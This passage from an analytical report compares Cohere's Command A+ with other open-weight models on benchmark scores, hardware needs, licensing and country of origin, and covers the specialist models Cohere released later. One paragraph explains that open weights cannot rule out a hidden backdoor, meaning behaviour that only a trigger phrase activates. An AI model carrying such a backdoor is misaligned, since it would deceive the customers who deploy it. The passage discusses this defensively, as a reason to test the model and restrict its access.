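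The median rose even though the tests got harder, probably because the group of models changed. Raschka's gallery has 110 models, 87 of which have pages on the Artificial Analysis website. On 2 November, only 15 of them had a total for version 5. If Artificial Analysis tested the newest models first, the median would come from a stronger group than before. Command A+ is still far behind the current large models, but the widening of the gap between October and November may be a poor measure of progress in those weeks.

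### The open-weight leaders in November

The strongest open-weight model on version 5 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a Chinese-language comparison from mid-November. It has almost 13 times as many parameters as Command A+. The table shows a selection of the models listed there, with the average time each takes to complete a task from the index:

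| Model | Developer and country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 | 22.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 | 21.4 |
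| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 | 38.8 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, UAE | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 | 4.7 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection, US | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 | 4.5 |
| **Command A+** | Cohere, Canada | 218 billion | 25 billion | 6 | 3.5 |

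Tencent's Hy4 may also belong near the top. It came second to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (&gt;150B)*. Its scores do not belong in the same table because that comparison uses a different scale, the Progress Index, which is a statistical estimate of general ability from many tests.

Command A+ finishes tasks quickly, partly because it writes little. It produced 54 million tokens across all the tests, about half the median for large open-weight models. But its work on these tasks mostly wasn't good enough for the speed to be an advantage. Beam 1.0 was faster and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL nearly as fast, and both scored higher.

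### The hardware argument

VentureBeat acknowledged at launch that Command A+ trailed DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax on general intelligence, but argued that a direct comparison left out Cohere's main advantage, efficient use of hardware. This is fair for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, which need at least four times as many GPUs as Command A+, so a bank with one small server could not run either.

MiniMax M2.7 is a counterexample. By the estimate in the May table, its weights fit on the same two H100s as Command A+, it uses fewer than half as many parameters per token, and it scored 13 points higher.

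The smaller models weaken the argument even more. Qwen3.6-27B scored nine points higher than Command A+, and Gemma 4 31B about two points higher. Both use roughly as many parameters per token as Command A+, so they do a similar amount of arithmetic, but they need only about an eighth and a seventh of the memory, respectively. Their 16-bit weights take up 54 and 62 gigabytes, so either model fits on one H100 without compression and avoids any loss of quality from using a 4-bit version. A company with two H100s could run a copy on each.

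The gap grew with Alibaba's next small model, Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in the same month that Command A+ scored 23. Willison (2026) called the model "truly astonishing" because it came within a point of far larger ones. Qwen3.8 27B still leads by 20 to 6 on version 5 of the index, though at its highest reasoning setting it takes 11 times as long per task as Command A+.

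Command A+ compares better with Mistral Medium 3.5. Their scores were two points apart. Mistral's model is dense, so it uses about five times as many parameters per token. Command A+ needs more memory but much less computation, which should make it cheaper to serve to many users at once.

### The licence

Command A+ is the first Cohere model under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to VentureBeat. Anyone can modify it and use it commercially without paying Cohere. The licence of the earlier Command A models ruled out commercial use.

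Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen models in the May table have the same licence as Command A+, and Artificial Analysis describes the licences of the three highest-scoring models as permissive. The licence gives Command A+ an advantage only over models whose developers wrote their own terms, such as MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Medium 3.5, because a company's lawyers have more to check.

Apache 2.0 also allows other companies to sell access to the model, but few appear to have done so. In November, Artificial Analysis listed one provider for Command A+, Cohere itself, and 18 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That count excludes companies that run the model privately, which are the customers Cohere most wants. The 4-bit version was downloaded about 86,000 times in a month, according to its Cohere Labs page, though a download doesn't mean that anyone used the model.

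### The country of origin

A customer that rules out Chinese models loses the seven highest-scoring models in the May table. Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Medium 3.5, Command A+, Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss-120b remain, all within six points of one another, so other qualities, such as language coverage and built-in citations, could reasonably decide the choice. Cohere's case is strongest with a government that also wants to avoid American suppliers, because that leaves only Mistral Medium 3.5 and Command A+.

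It is less clear how much the developer's country should matter. A company that runs a model on its own machines does not need to send data to the developer, wherever the developer is. Origin can still matter for procurement rules, technical support, future updates and any bias the model learned in training. These concerns matter more to a ministry than to a company that wants to sort invoices.

Choosing a Canadian model does not remove dependence on foreign suppliers either. Cohere gives minimum requirements only for chips from Nvidia, an American company. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its V4 models compatible with Huawei's chips to reduce China's reliance on Nvidia (Latent Space, 2026).

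The choice outside China has also improved since May. Inkling 2 Small, Mistral Large 4, K2 Horizon, Beam 1.0 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL all score at least eight points more than Command A+ on version 5. Most need more than two H100s. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's weights would take up only about 68 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter, so a customer that accepts an American model can now get a higher score from half the hardware Command A+ needs. A customer that accepts neither American nor Chinese models could use Mistral Large 4, which scores 20 points more than Command A+ but would need about eight H100s.

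## Which models Command A+ replaced and which specialists remained

In early December 2026, more than six months after Command A+ came out, Cohere still offered all four earlier Command A models. It had also released new specialist models for coding, documents and translation. The translation model is as large as Command A+ and scores higher on Cohere's translation tests.

### Dropped from the catalogue, still available

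Cohere replaced two general text models, Command A and Command A Reasoning, by promoting Command A+ instead, without switching the older models off. By June 2026, neither appeared in *Models Overview*, the catalogue on Cohere's website. The catalogue still listed two narrower models, Command A Vision and Command A Translate, alongside Command A+.

Cohere's *Deprecations* defines four stages for withdrawing a model. Cohere fully supports an active model and stops updating a legacy one. It closes a deprecated model to new customers, but anyone who used the model in the 90 days before the deprecation announcement can continue until the shutdown date. After that date, all requests to the model fail.

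None of the four models appears to have entered this process. Cohere's deprecation page listed none of them in late May. Its release notes, which run into the autumn and include *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault*, contain no retirement notice for them. In early December, Cohere's documentation listed all four as "Live". That is not one of the four official stages, so it is unclear whether Cohere still plans to update them.

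| Model | Cohere's documentation (December) | Cohere's catalogue (June) | Oracle | Microsoft (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | Live | Not shown | Offered, no retirement date | Generally available |
| Command A Reasoning | Live | Not shown | Offered, no retirement date | Not listed |
| Command A Vision | Live | Shown | Offered, no retirement date | Not listed |
| Command A Translate | Live | Shown | Not listed | Not listed |
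| Command A+ | Live | Shown | Not offered | Preview |

Cloud companies set their own timetables for retiring models. For customers who rent dedicated hardware, *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* commits Oracle to keeping each of its three Command A models for at least six months after the first replacement arrives. In June it listed the replacements only as "Tentative". Command A is available from more of the large cloud companies than Command A+. According to Cohere's documentation, neither Oracle nor Amazon offers Command A+. Microsoft sells both models, but its *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026* lists Command A+ as "Preview", the stage before general availability.

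These companies may also drop a model before Cohere does. Microsoft retired the August 2024 versions of Command R and Command R+, the generation before Command A, on 12 May 2026, and Oracle scheduled their retirement for 10 July. Cohere still lists both models as live. A customer that rents Command A Reasoning from Oracle therefore depends on Oracle's retirement schedule as well as Cohere's. A company that runs the weights on its own machines can keep using the model after either retirement date, as long as its licence allows the use.

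### Latest or final

Cohere's phrase "the last model in the Command A family" could mean that Command A+ is the latest model or the final one. The wording had not changed by December, but this proves little, because the same page still called Command A "our most performant model to date".

Later releases fit the second meaning better. Cohere has released no further Command A models. It has named several new models North, which is also the name of its workplace product, and its documentation calls these models "purpose-built". As of early December, it does not appear to have released a general successor to Command A+.

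Even if Command A+ is the last Command A model, Cohere could start another Command series, as it did in 2025 when it moved from Command R to Command A.

### What the new licence allows

The earlier models' licence prohibited commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index recorded in September 2025 that users of Command A Reasoning also had to accept an acceptable-use policy.

Cohere (2026) promised "no licensing restrictions" in its press release, which is nearly accurate. Under Apache 2.0, an insurer can use Command A+ to process claims, train it further on its own records and sell the result to other insurers, but it has to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed.

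Cohere had already used the Apache 2.0 licence in March for Transcribe, a speech-recognition model, although VentureBeat called Command A+ the first Cohere model under it. The licence was new only for the Command models, and Cohere did not apply it to all of the older ones. Command A Translate remains non-commercial. Cohere's catalogue lists Command A Vision as Apache 2.0, but Cohere released it under the non-commercial licence and has not explained the difference. A company that wants to use Vision commercially should check the licence that comes with the weights.

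### What Cohere has not released

Cohere calls Command A+ "open source", but Apache 2.0 applies only to what Cohere has published, mainly the finished weights. The European Open Source AI Index uses a broader standard that includes the training data, the training code and the base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions). The index found none of these when it assessed Command A Reasoning.

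Cohere has disclosed somewhat more about Command A+ in its EU summary, which describes the kinds of training data used. It does not appear to have released the data, the training code or the base model. Other developers can therefore modify Command A+, but they can't rebuild it or search its training data to check whether the model had seen the answers to the AIME 2025 questions.

Cohere also promised "zero hidden backdoors" and full visibility into the model's behaviour in its press release. Publishing the weights does not guarantee either. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and there is no reliable way to find one by inspecting the model's 218 billion weights. Customers can reduce the possible damage by testing the model and limiting what it can reach on their network.

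### A small model for coding

Cohere released North Mini Code under the Apache 2.0 licence on 9 June 2026, 20 days after Command A+. It is an MoE model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, trained for agentic coding, in which a model edits files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes. It accepts 256K tokens of input, twice as many as Command A+. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 30 gigabytes and fit easily on one H100. According to Cohere's *North Mini Code*, developers can use the hosted version free up to a rate limit or rent it for production through Model Vault.

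A coding model works through a harness, a program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. The mini-SWE-agent harness offers a single command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for editing, searching and tracking tasks, according to Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code*. A model trained on only one harness may struggle with another, so Cohere trained North Mini Code on several. Raschka notes that a small amount of the additional harness data improved its results in OpenCode by 10% without lowering those in another harness.

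No one appears to have published a comparison of the two models on the same coding tasks. Artificial Analysis scores North Mini Code 3 and Command A+ 6 on its general Intelligence Index, with average times of 2.0 and 2.9 minutes per task. The 6 matches Command A+'s score on version 5 of the index, where a model that declined every question would get about 5. These scores can't show which model is better at coding.

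### A reader for documents

Cohere Parse, released on 27 August, converts documents into structured text. It has 2.3 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 4.6 gigabytes. Cohere says it extracts text in reading order, along with tables, lists, forms and image captions. It also gives the position of each visual element on the page. Cohere offers the model through its own service and through Microsoft and Amazon.

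Parse has a context window of only 8K tokens and does not do later work such as matching an invoice to an order. A customer would pass its output to a model like Command A+. This brings back the two-step process that companies needed before Command A+, but Command A+ can check the extracted text against the original page.

Cohere does not appear to have published a comparison of Parse and Command A+ on the same documents. Parse may copy tables more accurately, or it may only be cheaper.

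Cohere also offers North Micro Vision, a general image model with 2.4 billion parameters. Cohere's *North Micro Vision Instruct* describes it as a compact base for prototypes and for further training on specific tasks.

### A translator as large as Command A+

North Small Translate, which Cohere released on 10 September, is the same size as Command A+, with 218 billion total and 25 billion active parameters. The two models share a foundation, and both need at least two H100s. North Small Translate takes only text, up to 16K tokens at a time, and covers more than 50 languages and regional variants.

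It is also the only one of these specialists that Cohere has directly compared with Command A+ on its own task. It scored 83.6 on WMT26, while Kocmi and colleagues give Command A+ 76.5 on the same test with the same judge. Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) also reports a score of 48.9 for translating two book chapters in one request, and Command A+ scored 30.5 on what appears to be the same test. Google's general model Gemma 4 31B, which has about a seventh as many parameters as Command A+, scored 79.5 on WMT26, also above Command A+'s 76.5.

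Cohere puts the cost of an average translation task at $0.000676 for North Small Translate and $0.005158 for Command A+, about 7.6 times as much. The models do a similar amount of computation per token, so the difference must come from the number of tokens or the price per token. North Small Translate used an average of 661 tokens per task, so at the same price per token, Command A+ would have needed about 5,000. Written reasoning could account for much of that, but Cohere does not give Command A+'s token count. It also does not explain which price it used for North Small Translate, which has no public price for production use.

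Cohere went back to a non-commercial licence for this model. RWS, which helped develop it, sells it to companies through its translation product, Language Weaver. A company that wants free commercial use of the weights still has to choose Command A+.

### Why Cohere kept making specialists

One explanation is that Command A+ did not do these jobs well enough. The evidence is strongest for translation, where a model of the same size and foundation scored about seven points higher on WMT26 than Command A+ did in tests by Kocmi and colleagues. Newer training data or RWS's help may account for some of the gap, but the gap still suggests that Command A+ fell short of what a model this large could do. Its coding was also weak for its class.

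The other explanation is that a specialist can do routine work more cheaply and quickly alongside a general model. North Mini Code uses about an eighth as many parameters per token as Command A+, and Parse uses at most about an eleventh. A company that scans thousands of forms a day has little reason to use a 218-billion-parameter model to copy the text. The dates support this explanation for coding, since Cohere must have been developing North Mini Code before customers could find any gaps in Command A+, though it could have found them in its own tests.

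On current evidence, the first explanation fits North Small Translate better, and the second fits North Mini Code and Parse better. Testers could check this by comparing Command A+ with North Mini Code on the same coding tasks and with Parse on the same scanned tables. If Command A+ were just as accurate, the two small models would save only money and time.

The specialists also differ in how much extra hardware they need. Two H100s running the 4-bit version of Command A+ have about 20 gigabytes of memory free. Parse would fit in that space but leave less memory for users' conversations. North Mini Code would not fit at 8 bits, and North Small Translate would need two more H100s.

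Cohere's speech models are a separate case, because Command A+ does not accept audio.

### The model behind North

North no longer depends on one particular language model. Its core model in August 2025 was Command A Reasoning. A year later, Cohere's product page described North as "powered by Command, Compass, Embed, and Rerank" and presented Command A+ as the current Command model, so Command A+ was probably North's main language model by then. The other three components handle search, so North still used specialist models for that work.

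On 5 October 2026, Cohere released North 2, which it calls "model agnostic" (Cohere, *North 2*). Customers can use Cohere's models or bring their own. Administrators choose which models each team may use and can track token use by person and by agent (Riley, 2026, *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration*). A company could give Command A+ to most of its staff and a cheaper coding model to its programmers. Cohere does not appear to have named a default model.

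Cohere's product vice president, Paul Teyssier, told VentureBeat that customers can also swap North 2's search components and harness. Cohere presents this as protection against depending on a single supplier, according to *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026). The company gave no performance benchmarks for North 2, so it is not known how well it works with Command A+ compared with other models.

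Model Vault has changed in the same way and now runs open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Google, Alibaba and others alongside Cohere's own. Cohere tells customers they can "choose the right model for each task". The example in its instructions uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model scored 33 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, and Command A+ scored 6.
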